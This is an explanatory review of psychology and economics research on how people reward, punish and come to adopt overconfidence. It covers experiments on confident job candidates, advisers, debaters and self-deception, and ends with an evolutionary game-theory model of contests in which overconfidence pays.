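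In the first experiment, 444 online participants practised guessing emotions from photographs of faces. They then chose one of two men as a partner for a round in which the pair's average score would determine their chances of winning $50. Half of the participants read a statement from each man. One man was confident that he had done better than the vast majority of people, and the other thought he had probably scored below average. The rest watched short videos in which the men answered questions such as where they came from and never mentioned the test. The confident man stretched his arms over the chairs beside him, looked up at the interviewer and spoke firmly. The cautious man leaned forward, looked down and spoke softly and timidly.

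After choosing, participants learned that both men had scored below average, and they chose again. The researchers repeated the experiment with female candidates and 311 new participants. They then ran it in a laboratory with 256 students, some of whom questioned the candidates in person for a minute. These students learned that both candidates had average scores.

| Share choosing the confident candidate | Before scores | After scores |
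|---|---|---|
| Men, confidence stated in words | 68% | 40% |
| Men, confident manner on video | 69% | 67% |
| Women, confidence stated in words | 69% | 38% |
| Women, confident manner on video | 71% | 66% |
| Laboratory, confidence stated in words | 60% | 37% |
| Laboratory, confident manner in person | 66% | 65% |

In every version, confidence helped candidates before the scores came out. Afterwards, most people abandoned the candidate who had boasted in words, but hardly anyone abandoned the one who had only looked confident. A further repeat with 201 participants used a harder test, on guessing ages, in place of the emotion test, and participants learned that each candidate had scored two out of ten when the average was six. The result was nearly the same, so vagueness about how badly the candidates had done does not explain the difference.

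The third experiment, with 462 people, directly tested whether candidates could plausibly deny having been confident. After the poor scores came out, both candidates said they had expected them and had never been confident. Participants rated each candidate's believability from 1 to 6. The candidate who had boasted in words was rated 2.33, and the one who had only looked confident was rated 3.63.

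But the denial may have been more believable because it was more likely to be true. A man who sprawls across three chairs while talking about his home town has said nothing about the test with photographs of faces. If so, participants kept choosing him because they saw no evidence that he had been overconfident about the test.

### Tying a confident manner to a checkable claim

The fourth experiment tested confidence expressed without words. All 536 people in the analysis watched the same videos, about 20 seconds long, of two men answering questions on a tablet. One nodded and tapped the screen smoothly, while the other moved his head slowly from side to side and hesitated. The researchers told half of the participants that the men were taking the emotion test, and the other half that they were rating products online. Everyone then learned that both men had scored below average on the emotion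 test.

Before the scores came out, 83% of those who thought they were watching the test chose the confident man, as did 77% of those who thought they were watching product ratings. Afterwards the shares fell to 47% and 63%. The gestures were identical, but they lost more of their appeal when viewers could connect them with a bad result. This rules out the idea that people find a confident manner so attractive that they overlook any failure.

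It does not answer the objection about the man on the chairs, because someone may be sure of his taste in products and have no view of his skill at reading faces. The fifth experiment partly answers that objection. 302 students played managers and watched clips of two advisers recommending business decisions, such as adding a product line. One adviser seemed sure of both his decisions, and the second seemed sure of one and hesitant about the other. Some students watched with the sound on. Others did the same but also read a statement of how confident each adviser was. The rest watched with the sound off, so that they could not easily connect an adviser's manner with a particular decision. The students then learned that each adviser had been right once and wrong once.

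| Share choosing the confident adviser | As better at the job, before results | As better at the job, after results | As right about a further decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip with sound and written statement | 71% | 42% | 32% |
| Clip with sound | 83% | 45% | 38% |
| Silent clip | 73% | 56% | 57% |

Students who watched the silent clips rated the confident adviser's confidence in his decisions at 4.91 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.31 for the cautious adviser. So people do take general self-assurance as a sign of confidence about the task at hand, and there was some overconfidence for them to punish.

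However, students who watched the silent clips saw the adviser as less confident than the other students did. Those who heard the clips rated his confidence in his decisions at 5.32, and those who also read the statement rated it at 5.47. When the researchers held these ratings constant, the difference between the silent clips and the clips with statements shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The difference between the silent clips and the clips with sound fell by almost half but remained. Tenney and colleagues reply that perceived confidence in a specific decision is a measure of deniability, since an adviser who clearly seemed sure has less room to deny it. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment can't fully separate an adviser who could deny his confidence from one who simply seemed less confident.

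Even with that doubt, the explanation accounts for both sides of the original disagreement. It predicts that witnesses would lose credibility, since they swore to specific facts, and that group members would keep their status, since their confident manner wasn't tied to any specific claim. It also held for more than one kind of overconfidence. Observers responded in much the same way to boasting candidates who overrated themselves relative to others and to advisers who were too sure of particular decisions.

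### Losing an undeserved advantage and being punished

An overconfident person can fall a long way in others' opinion without suffering a penalty that should deter her. Suppose that she and a modest colleague are equally able, but people rate her a point higher because she seems more confident. If they learn the truth and rate the two equally, she loses an undeserved advantage but is no worse off than if she had been modest all along. Her overconfidence has hurt her only if she ends up rated below her colleague.

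In the 2019 experiments, the confident and cautious candidates always had equal results, so the confident candidate's average rating minus the cautious candidate's is the lead due to confidence. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Lead of the confident person over an equally able cautious one | Before results | After results |
|---|---|---|
| Men, stated in words | +1.20 | −0.39 |
| Men, manner only | +1.05 | +0.37 |
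| Women, stated in words | +1.24 | −0.42 |
| Women, manner only | +1.20 | +0.23 |
| Laboratory, stated in words | +0.58 | −0.63 |
| Laboratory, manner only | +0.79 | +0.38 |
| Tablet videos, manner tied to the test | +1.89 | −0.16 |
| Tablet videos, manner not tied to the test | +1.45 | +0.41 |
| Advisers, clip with sound and statement | +0.80 | −0.35 |
| Advisers, clip with sound | +1.31 | −0.23 |
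| Advisers, silent clip | +0.77 | −0.03 |

People who stated their confidence in words were punished in every comparison. Those who showed it only in their manner, with no clear link to the result, lost between half and all of their lead but did not fall clearly below their cautious rivals. In the tablet videos and adviser clips where viewers could tie a confident manner to a result, the confident person lost his whole lead and ended slightly behind, but the deficits (−0.16 and −0.23) could be due to chance. The evidence that people punish a confident manner, even when it is clearly about something checkable, is therefore weaker than the evidence that they stop rewarding it.

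The averages behind the table also complicate the idea that overconfident candidates were punished. In the experiment with male candidates, the man who boasted in words and the man who looked confident ended with similarly low ratings, 2.80 and 2.82. The ratings of their cautious rivals differed much more. The one who had written that he probably scored below average stayed at 3.19, while the one who had only looked timid dropped from 3.07 to 2.45. The written forecast had been correct, and participants seem to have given the man credit for knowing himself. The same happened with the female candidates. Most of the reversal in those two experiments came from participants rewarding accurate self-assessment, which the timid candidates on video had no opportunity to show.

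The laboratory version gives better evidence of a penalty aimed at the boaster. His final score was 3.50, compared with 4.33 for the candidate who had only acted confident. But students had only read about the boaster, while they had met the other candidate in person, and it may be harder to think badly of someone after a minute's pleasant conversation.

Whether overconfidence pays then depends on how likely discovery is. Let B be the lead a confident person enjoys if nobody finds out, L the deficit if somebody does, and p the chance of being found out. On average, confidence is worth having when:

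(1 − p) × B − p × L > 0, or p < B / (B + L)

With the ratings of the boastful male candidate (B = 1.20, L = 0.39), boasting brings a net gain unless the chance of discovery is above about 75%. With the laboratory figures (B = 0.58, L = 0.63), the limit is about 48%. When confidence is expressed only through manner and L is zero or negative, it brings a net gain at any chance of discovery below 100%. These calculations treat one rating as the whole reward. They also compare a very confident person with a downcast one, so the true limits may be lower for a boaster competing against a calm realist. Still, they show that punishment has to be fairly likely before it outweighs the initial benefit.

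### Whether people check

In these experiments, the researchers told participants the truth. *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) also examined what happens when people might have to pay for it. In the first study, people could see how accurate their advisers had been. Confidence made accurate advisers more credible, but confident advisers who had been inaccurate received low ratings, much as the witnesses had. In the second study, information about accuracy was either unavailable or costly, and confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate.

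People were also less interested in buying an adviser's record the more confident she was. This is a sensible way to save money if they assume that confident advisers are usually right, since a check seems most worthwhile where there is most doubt. But it also protects overconfident advisers, whom a check would expose. The chance of discovery in the calculation above is therefore not fixed, and confidence is one of the things that lower it.

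People may also fail to notice overconfidence when they have the information they need. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment in which adults and children of five and six heard from two witnesses to an accident, each of whom was right once and wrong once. One witness was confident both times, and the other was confident only when she was right. Adults later trusted the witness whose confidence had matched her accuracy. The children trusted the one who had always been confident, and so did adults who had been given something else to think about. The paper's explanation is that noticing poor calibration takes mental effort. A listener has to remember how sure each person was of each claim and compare that with what happened.

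The 2019 experiments made it easy to compare candidates' claims with their scores. In the first experiment, the researchers showed participants the candidates' written statements again just before revealing the scores. At work, people are rarely reminded of a colleague's boasts just as the results arrive.

### Settings that supply the feedback

A real setting reproduces the conditions under which boasters suffered only if there is a record of what a person claimed, a result that is clearly hers, and somebody who compares the two before the decision about her is made. Forecasting competitions come closest. In contests like the one that Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) studied in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, people record predictions about political events, and the organisers can compare their confidence with what happened. Recruiters in competitive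 swimming can similarly ask for an applicant's times. A company can test a skill that an applicant claims to have, such as fluency in Spanish, but it will find it harder to test a claim to be a good leader.

Jurors get much less feedback in real trials than the witness experiments might suggest. Cross-examination can expose a mistake about when a thief left a room, but jurors rarely learn whether the witness identified the right person. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how, before the dangers of mistaken identification were understood, an officer might show a witness a line-up made up entirely of suspects, with none of the usual known innocent people. If she chose hesitantly, the officer might then tell her she had clearly chosen correctly, which would make her more confident. By the trial she could honestly and confidently identify an innocent man, and the jury might convict him on that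 evidence alone. DNA testing later revealed the error in some cases, but too late to affect how the jury judged the witness.

Most organisations lie somewhere between a forecasting contest and a courtroom. A salesperson's figures arrive every month and are hard to disown. A strategy may take years to fail, and by then its author has moved on and the failure can be partly blamed on other people or the economy. In joint work, like the MBA teams' projects, it is hard to tell whose judgement was poor. People in meetings often sound confident but rarely write down probabilities, so even when a project plainly fails, a colleague who backed it loudly may have said nothing specific enough to be wrong.

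Tenney and colleagues suggest that familiarity could help, because people who have seen a colleague in many situations may recognise when she is more confident than usual and compare that with how things turned out. Strangers, job applicants, consultants and presidential candidates have no such history with the people judging them, so they are more likely to benefit from a bold manner. The researchers did not test this, and the MBA teams give some reason to doubt it, since over-claimers still had higher status after seven weeks together.

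People also have to believe the feedback. A person whose claim has failed can call the test inaccurate or the people who reported the result dishonest, and so regain some of the deniability she lost by speaking plainly. Laboratory participants had no reason to doubt the scores and no loyalty to the candidates, but voters often have both, and a politician's supporters may never accept that a prediction failed.

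## Experiments on markets for advice, choosing leaders and persuading others

Many of the listeners in the experiments so far had little to lose by trusting the wrong person. Investors, consultants' clients and members of a team that shares a bonus can lose a lot, which might make them more careful. Researchers have studied choices like theirs by paying listeners for good decisions and speakers for being believed. Some have also paid speakers to report their private beliefs honestly, which helps show whether successful speakers believed their own claims.

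### When it makes sense to follow the more confident person

Price and Stone tested the confidence heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004) by asking college students to compare two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

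Suppose two advisers predict that the same ten stocks will rise, and seven do. The adviser who gave each stock a 70% chance of rising was well calibrated, while the one who said 95% was overconfident, even though both were right about the same seven stocks. Price and Stone found that students thought more confident advisers knew more. In the last experiment, students also thought these advisers had been right more often about whether stocks would rise or fall. So the students seem to have liked confidence because they took it as a sign of knowledge and a good record.

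Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, point out that research of this kind has typically used imaginary decisions with no money at stake. They ran three paid experiments to test a more favourable view of the heuristic, based on an earlier mathematical model by Thomas and McFadyen. In that model, people express confidence in proportion to their evidence. If two such people want the same outcome, the less informed one does best by deferring to the one who sounds surer.

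In the first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. On the key trials, one partner had a police-style composite picture that closely resembled one of the faces, and the other had a picture that did not strongly resemble any of them. They could talk for up to two minutes but could not show each other their pictures. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed. In the later experiments, participants instead judged which of two simple shapes was closer in size to a third.

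| Whose answer the pair accepted | Partner with strong evidence | Partner with weak evidence | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| Shapes | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Shapes, some pairs using instant messages | 85% | 10% | 6% |

People with strong evidence were more confident and usually got their way. In a pilot study, people working alone chose the right face 7% of the time with a weak picture and 73% with a strong one. Discussion raised accuracy to 60% for the partner with the weak picture and lowered it to 66% for the partner with the strong one.

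Pulford and colleagues varied the evidence people saw and let their confidence follow from it, so some people may have won by giving better reasons, such as a matching mouth or hairstyle. Shapes gave people much less to describe, yet the better-informed partner won more often with shapes than with faces. This suggests that people could persuade their partners without giving reasons, though the shape task was easier. Pairs also earned more by agreeing on the wrong face than by disagreeing about the right one, which may explain why they seldom disagreed, but not why the better-informed partner won so often.

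Trusting the more confident person works only when confidence tracks evidence. Suppose one colleague is right 90% of the time, another is right 60% of the time, and both say so. A listener who follows the more confident colleague will be right 90% of the time. If the weaker colleague starts claiming to be 95% sure, the listener will be right only 60% of the time.

Something like this happened on a small scale in the last experiment. People with strong evidence suggested an answer first on 73% of trials, so speed was a useful guide to who knew more. But people who often suggested an answer first were more persuasive even when their evidence was weak (a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.40 when it was strong). When their evidence was weak, more dominant and less open people persuaded their partners more often.

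Pairs who typed to each other did about as well as pairs who sat face to face. In the group experiments, people conveyed much of their confidence through posture and tone of voice, but these results suggest that a quick answer can convey it too.

In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers regarded moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when the situation was highly certain. This makes sense, because someone who is 95% sure of next year's share prices may not understand how unpredictable they are, but the same confidence about something predictable is reasonable. However, in Price and Stone's last experiment, students who enjoyed thinking hard seemed to like the overconfident adviser more, so people who enjoy thinking evidently don't always question their first impressions.

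### Advisers who compete for customers

Pulford and colleagues expect the heuristic to fail when the speaker and listener have different interests. A used-car dealer may know more about a car than the customer does, but the customer has good reason to discount the dealer's confidence. Professional advisers are often in a similar position, since they earn money when people buy their advice, even if the advice is bad.

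Radzevick and Moore (2011) report three experiments in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*. In the first, advisers competed to sell their advice. In the second, each adviser had her own customer and no rivals. Advisers were overconfident in both, and overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they had rivals. The third experiment showed that competition drove overconfidence even when some advisers were better than others.

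Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes a competition between advisers selling advice to customers who had to guess weights. Before buying, customers could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights the adviser had chosen. More confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when customers only had to decide whether to buy from a single adviser.

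Competition between advisers turns a small exaggeration into a large gain, much as a small price cut can win a whole market. Suppose four advisers have equally good evidence, each is 60% sure, and customers buy from whoever is most confident. If all four are honest, each gets a quarter of the customers. An adviser who claims to be 65% sure gets all of them, until somebody else claims 70%. An adviser without rivals gains nothing by exaggerating if customers would already have paid for advice from someone who was 60% sure.

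In later rounds, customers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger. This seems to conflict with the witness experiments, in which a single error made people trust the confident witness less than the uncertain one, but the mock jurors had a modest witness to turn to. Once competition has pushed every adviser to exaggerate, a customer who leaves one overconfident adviser will probably end up with another.

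These experiments recorded the confidence advisers expressed, which may have been higher than the confidence they felt. Van Zant (2021) examined that difference in *Strategically Overconfident (to a Fault)*, which reports four experiments and a survey of professional advisers. Advisers expressed more overconfidence than people who made judgements in private, even after recipients had punished them for it. They deliberately expressed more confidence than they privately felt when they knew that others would judge their competence and when looking competent served their interests. Neither self-deception nor a sincere wish to help explained their greater overconfidence.

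Van Zant's results suggest that customers' gullibility is not the only reason advisers exaggerate, since advisers continued to do so when punished for it. Customers who learn to penalise overconfidence may protect themselves from a particular adviser without making advisers in general more honest.

### Choosing a representative

When a team picks one of its members for a job, its interests are much closer to the candidates' interests, because everyone may gain if the ablest person gets it. Reuben, Rey-Biel and colleagues (2011), in *The Emergence of Male Leadership in Competitive Environments*, studied such choices among MBA students at the University of Chicago. The students first spent 150 seconds adding sets of four two-digit numbers and learned their scores. Fifteen months later, the researchers asked them to recall those scores in private and paid $50 to anyone whose answer was within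 one of their actual score.

The students then formed groups of two to four, and each group chose a representative to do the same task against representatives of four other groups. Each member of the winning group received $4 for every correct answer their representative gave, and the other groups got nothing. Before a five-minute discussion, each student announced the score they expected to get, which nobody could check. Representatives also received a fee whether they won or lost, set at $0, $20 or $75 depending on the group.

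Men remembered getting 2.3 more answers right than they had, and women 0.9 more. Groups relied heavily on these inflated figures. Having the best actual past score in the group raised a student's chance of selection by about 65 percentage points, and having the best remembered score raised it by about 75. Remembered scores also explained the groups' choices better than actual scores did. This was a mistake because, as the table shows, actual scores predicted representatives' performance much better.

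| Basis for choosing | Correlation with the representative's later score | Women's share of representatives if groups had chosen on this basis |
|---|---|---|
| Actual past score | 0.86 | 21% |
| Remembered score | 0.51 | 16% |
| Announced score | 0.41 | 12% |

In practice, women made up 14% of the representatives. The researchers attribute the shortfall to men's greater overconfidence, since groups did not choose men who claimed lower scores than women. But the difference between 21% and 14% is only about two representatives, so the experiment gives a poor estimate of the size of the effect on women elsewhere.

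The evidence that groups chose overconfident people is stronger. On average, representatives remembered giving 14.4 correct answers but had given 10.7, an overestimate of 3.7. The average overestimate across all the students was only about 2. In the competition, the representatives got 10.9 right, so their higher expectations didn't reflect any improvement.

Groups could have made this mistake even if nobody was swayed by a confident manner. A person can announce the highest score because she is very good, because she overrates herself, or both. A group that chooses whoever announces the highest score will therefore tend to get someone who is both better and more overconfident than average. The loss can be small, and Reuben and colleagues estimate that a group that avoided the error would have gained about half a correct answer, or roughly 5% of a typical representative's score.

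Most of the exaggeration seems to have been sincere. The students stood to earn $50 by remembering their scores accurately, and about half announced exactly the score they had privately recalled. Announced scores were on average 0.08 higher than remembered ones when representatives received no fee, and 0.93 higher when they received $75. The fee encouraged bluffing, but it inflated the claims less than faulty memory did. The experiment may understate how much people usually bluff, because the students had just written down an honest figure and many knew one another.

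People often advise women to boast more. Paola Sapienza, one of the researchers, argues in an article by Rosner that this does not help organisations, because they would then have to choose among candidates who all exaggerate their abilities. She suggests handicapping the biggest braggarts instead. An organisation would need to know who they were, because taking the same number of points off every claim would not change the ranking. If it had reliable records of past performance, it could ignore the claims altogether.

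### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The Chicago students misremembered their scores even though they were paid for accuracy. One explanation is that people enjoy thinking well of themselves. Another, which the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976, is that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. He and the psychologist William von Hippel developed this theory in 2011.

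Solda explains that lying takes mental effort because a liar has to keep both the truth and the invented version in mind. The effort can show, for instance in slower answers, and a liar who is caught may be punished. Someone who believes her own exaggeration has only one version to remember and nothing to hide. But she may take on tasks she can't do, so self-deception is worthwhile only if she gains more from convincing others than she loses through such mistakes.

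The theory's two main predictions are that people become more confident in private when they expect to have to persuade somebody, and that this extra confidence makes them more persuasive. If people overrate themselves only because it feels good, expecting an audience should not change their private confidence.

Schwardmann and van der Weele tested both predictions in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). In their main experiment, 288 people in Munich took a ten-minute intelligence test in groups of four. The researchers then told half of them, the contestants, that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short interviews that they had done well on the test. The other half knew nothing about the interviews.

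Everyone then privately reported how likely they thought they were to be among the top two in their group. They did this by choosing between a bet that paid €3 if they were in the top two and lotteries with various chances of paying €3. Someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of being in the top two should prefer the lottery only when its chance of paying is higher than 60%. If she overstates her confidence, she might get the bet when the lottery would have given her a better chance of winning.

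Half of the people in each group are in the top two, so accurate beliefs would average 50%. The control group averaged 57.8% and the contestants 62.0%. Expecting to persuade someone raised confidence by 4.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 8.4), or about 0.23 standard deviations, which is roughly a third of the contestants' overconfidence. The control group showed the other two-thirds with no interview to prepare for. Either people carry the habit of self-promotion into situations where they have no immediate use for it, or this part of their overconfidence needs a different explanation.

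The result from the main experiment is no longer statistically significant if one very pessimistic member of the control group is left out. But the researchers repeated the test with 400 more people and found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%. They also looked for other motives, such as wanting to feel less guilty about lying or to look consistent to the experimenter, and found no evidence for them.

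To test the second prediction, the researchers needed to change contestants' confidence without changing their ability. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a coloured ball drawn by a computer. The ball had a 75% chance of being black and a 25% chance of being red for contestants in the top two, and the reverse for everyone else. A contestant who thought she had a 60% chance of being in the top two should raise that to about 82% after a black ball and lower it to about 33% after a red one. A quarter of draws are misleading on average, so equally able people went into the interviews with very different levels of confidence.

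The people from the control group now acted as employers and could win €10 for judging accurately. In each interview, the contestant stated in one sentence the probability that she was in the top two. Among contestants with the same true standing, employers rated those who had drawn a black ball 5.7 percentage points higher (0.9 to 10.4). The researchers estimate that each extra point of private confidence raised evaluations by 0.32 points.

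This benefit arose partly because more confident contestants could name higher numbers. But private confidence still raised evaluations when the researchers held the stated number constant, and the two influences appeared to be about equally important. This is some of the best evidence that sincere belief has an effect beyond the words used. It is not conclusive, because contestants chose which number to say, so two people who both said 80% after drawing different balls may have differed in how willing they were to exaggerate.

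The two estimates suggest that the benefit of self-deception in this setting was small. If the interview raised private confidence by 4.2 points and each point of confidence raised the evaluation by 0.32 points, a contestant gained about 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. With the larger effect from the repeat experiment, the gain would be about 2 points. Gains of this size could add up over a lifetime of interviews and negotiations, but they would rarely decide a single interview.

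The theory also implies that sincere belief matters most when listeners are good at spotting lies. In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute tutorial on signs of lying. Private confidence had no detectable benefit in these sessions, and employers seemed to recognise real ability. This appears to count against the theory, but the result is inconclusive because very few contestants in those sessions happened to draw a misleading ball, which made it hard to separate confidence from ability.

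### Choosing what to find out about oneself

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, tested whether people deceive themselves by choosing convenient information. About 600 Americans took a general-knowledge quiz online. Half of them then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their own scores. The other half did these two tasks in the opposite order. Nobody knew about the second task until they had finished the first. Each task had two measures, and people could earn up to $2 on each by persuading reviewers better, or estimating more accurately, than other participants.

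The researchers later repeated part of the experiment in a laboratory with 100 students, and this time they also paid the reviewers for guessing scores correctly.

| Average number of correct answers | Online, persuasion first | Online, accuracy first | Laboratory, persuasion first | Laboratory, accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 23.8 | 23.9 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| Own estimate | 23.2 | 22.5 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
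| Estimate minus actual score | −0.6 | −1.4 | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Reviewers' guess | 22.4 | 21.8 | 23.1 | 22.0 |

People who had to persuade first rated their own performance more highly than those who aimed for accuracy first, as the theory predicts. Online, they still underestimated their scores, but by less than the others did, so the wish to persuade made them more accurate on average. But they overestimated their rank more, thinking they had beaten 73% of other participants, which was about 23 percentage points too high, compared with about 19 points for the others. The prospect of persuading turned underestimation into overestimation only in the laboratory.

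In one version of the experiment, participants could pick ten quiz questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. Online, people preparing to persuade picked questions of which they had got 80% right, compared with 67% for people preparing to be accurate. The gap arose because the accuracy group picked unusually hard questions, which is sensible for people who want to be accurate, since checking an answer they are sure of teaches them little. The persuaders' selection was almost perfectly representative of their whole quiz, so the gap is weak evidence that they were looking for flattering news. The evidence was better among the laboratory students, where the persuaders' chosen questions made their performance look 12 percentage points better than it was.

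Online, reviewers guessed that people who had written their essays first got 0.55 more answers right than others did. In the laboratory the difference was about 1, but it could have been due to chance. Combining the laboratory students with the online participants who had chosen their own feedback, the researchers estimated that each extra answer people believed they had got right raised reviewers' guesses by about 0.63.

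That estimate assumes that the order of the tasks affected the essays only by changing what the writers believed. But people who had just given an honest estimate may have felt bound to repeat it in their essays, and people who wrote first were less tired. In the abstract of the journal version, Soldà and colleagues call the evidence on persuasiveness only suggestive, which seems right.

There is also some doubt about what raised people's confidence, because they estimated their scores after writing the essay and may have talked themselves into a higher opinion while arguing for it. In the Munich experiments, contestants became more confident before they had said anything to anyone.

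### Debaters who come to believe their side

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested whether the same thing happens to experienced persuaders by surveying 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organisers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement, and give the team 15 minutes to prepare. Because the assignment is random, any systematic difference in belief between the two sides must come from having to argue for or against the motion.

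Just before each debate, the researchers asked debaters how likely it was that certain factual claims, which would help one side, were true. They also asked how likely the proposing side was to win most of the other debates on the same motion. Leaving out the debaters' own debate meant their answers would reflect faith in the position, not in their own skill. Finally, debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

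Debaters could win a cash prize for accurate answers. The chance of winning was:

chance of winning = 1 − (outcome − stated probability)²

Here the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a debater privately believes that a statement has a 60% chance of being true. If she says 60%, her chance of winning the prize is 76%. If she exaggerates and says 80%, her chance falls to 72%.

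Debaters found facts that favored their assigned side more believable and became more confident that their side had the better case, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect on charitable giving was weak. On average, the effects were about 21% as large as in comparable laboratory studies, which may have used more divisive topics or been published because their results were striking. Still, on two of the three measures, the gap between the randomly assigned sides was larger than the gap associated with debaters' political views.

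An hour of hearing the other side's arguments did not noticeably close the gap, although debaters afterwards counted more good arguments for their opponents than they had before. At the two online tournaments, the researchers also varied the prize between €5 and €50 and found no significant difference. But even the larger prize gave debaters little reason to be careful. In the example above, exaggerating by 20 points costs an expected 20 cents with the small prize and €2 with the large one, and the researchers paid out on only a few randomly chosen answers. A lawyer who turns down a good settlement because she has come to believe her own case could lose far more.

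More experienced and successful debaters distorted the facts less, but they were just as prone to overrate their side's chances. The tournaments' expert judges correctly predicted that debaters would persuade themselves, so people can evidently know this bias well and still have it for years.

These debaters became too sure of a case they were assigned, so the results bear more on overprecision than on the belief that one is better than other people. They also offer some evidence that sincere belief is rewarded, since judges gave higher scores to debaters whose views happened to match the side they drew. Conviction may have made these debaters more persuasive, but people also tend to know more arguments for what they already believe, which would help a debater with 15 minutes to prepare even if she spoke without conviction.

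## Evolutionary models of contests in which overconfidence pays

In the experiments so far, overconfident people gained because somebody believed them. In 2011 the political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published a mathematical model in which overconfident people gain without deceiving anyone else. Two rivals each decide whether to claim a prize, and neither knows exactly how strong the other is. Sometimes the stronger one wrongly thinks she is outmatched and gives way. Someone who overrates herself is more likely to have claimed the prize when that happens, and so she gets it.

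The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy's "fitness" is how much it earns. Strategies with higher fitness become more common, either because the people who use them leave more descendants or because others copy them. Johnson and Fowler wanted to explain how a false belief could survive this process in competition with accurate ones.

### The rules of the contest

Van Veelen and Nowak explain in *Evolution* (2011), a commentary on the model, that a player who claims the prize unopposed gets it, and that if both players claim it, they fight. The stronger player always wins the fight. If neither player claims the prize, neither gets it. If the prize is worth r and a fight reduces each player's payoff by c, the possible results for one player are as follows.

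| What the player does | Rival claims | Rival gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, and is the stronger | r − c | r |
| Claims, and is the weaker | −c | r |
| Gives way | 0 | 0 |

Each player has a real capability, θ (theta), which decides who would win a fight. She sees her rival's capability with an error, which in the simplest version is +ε (epsilon) half the time and −ε the other half. She may also misjudge herself by a fixed amount, k. If k is zero she is unbiased, if it is positive she is overconfident, and if it is negative she is underconfident. She then follows a simple rule, which is to claim the prize if she seems to be the stronger:

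claim if θ(own) + k > θ(rival) + error

Let a be her real advantage, θ(own) − θ(rival), which is negative if she is the weaker. She always claims when a + k is above ε, claims half the time when it is between −ε and ε, and never claims when it is below −ε. If P is her chance of claiming and Q is her rival's, her expected fitness is:

if she is the stronger: P × (r − Q × c)

if she is the weaker: P × [(1 − Q) × r − Q × c]

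### When the gain outweighs the loss

Suppose that the prize is worth 2, a fight reduces each player's payoff by 1, and errors in judging strength are 0.5 in either direction. A player who is stronger than her unbiased rival by 0.2 cannot reliably tell that she is. If she is unbiased too, each of them claims the prize half the time, and she earns an average of 0.5 × (2 − 0.5 × 1) = 0.75. If she overrates herself by 0.5, she always claims it and earns an average of 1.5.

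Against a rival who is stronger by 0.7, the same bias hurts her. An unbiased player would always give way and earn nothing. The overconfident player claims half the time, and because the rival always fights, she loses 0.5 on average. In other contests the bias makes no difference.

| Player's real position | Expected fitness if unbiased | Expected fitness if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger by 0.7 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
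| Stronger by 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Weaker by 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weaker by 0.7 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Weaker by 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The same pattern holds for any r, c and ε when the bias is as large as the error. Overconfidence helps a player who is stronger by less than ε, because she now claims every time instead of half the time, which raises her average payoff by ½ × (r − c/2). It hurts a player who is weaker by between ε and 2ε, because she starts some fights she is certain to lose, which lowers her average payoff by ½ × c.

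These two ranges are equally wide. If ε is small compared with the differences in strength across the population, a player is about equally likely to meet a rival in either range, so overconfidence pays when:

r − c/2 > c, or r/c > 3/2

The benefit-to-cost ratio, r/c, is 2 in the example, so the average gain of 0.75 exceeds the average loss of 0.5. If errors are large, the threshold is usually somewhat lower than 3/2, because people of similar strength are more common than people of very different strength, so a player meets more rivals in the range where her bias helps.

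### Which populations can last

When r/c is above 3/2, overconfidence beats unbiased rivals and persists even after everyone has it. If everyone overrates themselves by ε, the stronger player always claims. A player who became even more overconfident would only add claims against stronger rivals, who are sure to fight. One who went back to judging herself accurately would lose more in missed prizes than she saved by avoiding fights.

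Against unbiased rivals, underconfidence is an advantage only if r/c is below 1/3, when the benefit of avoiding fights exceeds the value of the prizes lost. A player who underrates herself by ε gives up half of the prizes she could have taken without a fight from clearly weaker rivals. She also stops claiming against slightly stronger rivals, who would have let her have the prize half the time.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio (r/c) | Populations that can last when errors are ±ε and small |
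|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | Everyone overconfident |
| Between 1/3 and 3/2 | Everyone unbiased, or a mixture of overconfident and underconfident players |
| Below 1/3 | Everyone underconfident |

The mixture in the middle row resembles the Hawk–Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s to explain why animals of the same species often settle disputes without serious injury. Hawks fight for what they want and doves give way. A hawk does well among doves, but as hawks spread they increasingly meet and injure one another, and when fighting is costly enough the two types can coexist. In Johnson and Fowler's model, an extremely overconfident player would be a hawk and an extremely underconfident one a dove. With only two types in the population, one overrating themselves by ε and the other underrating themselves by ε, the rules above give the balance:

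share who are overconfident = (3r − c) / (r + 2c)

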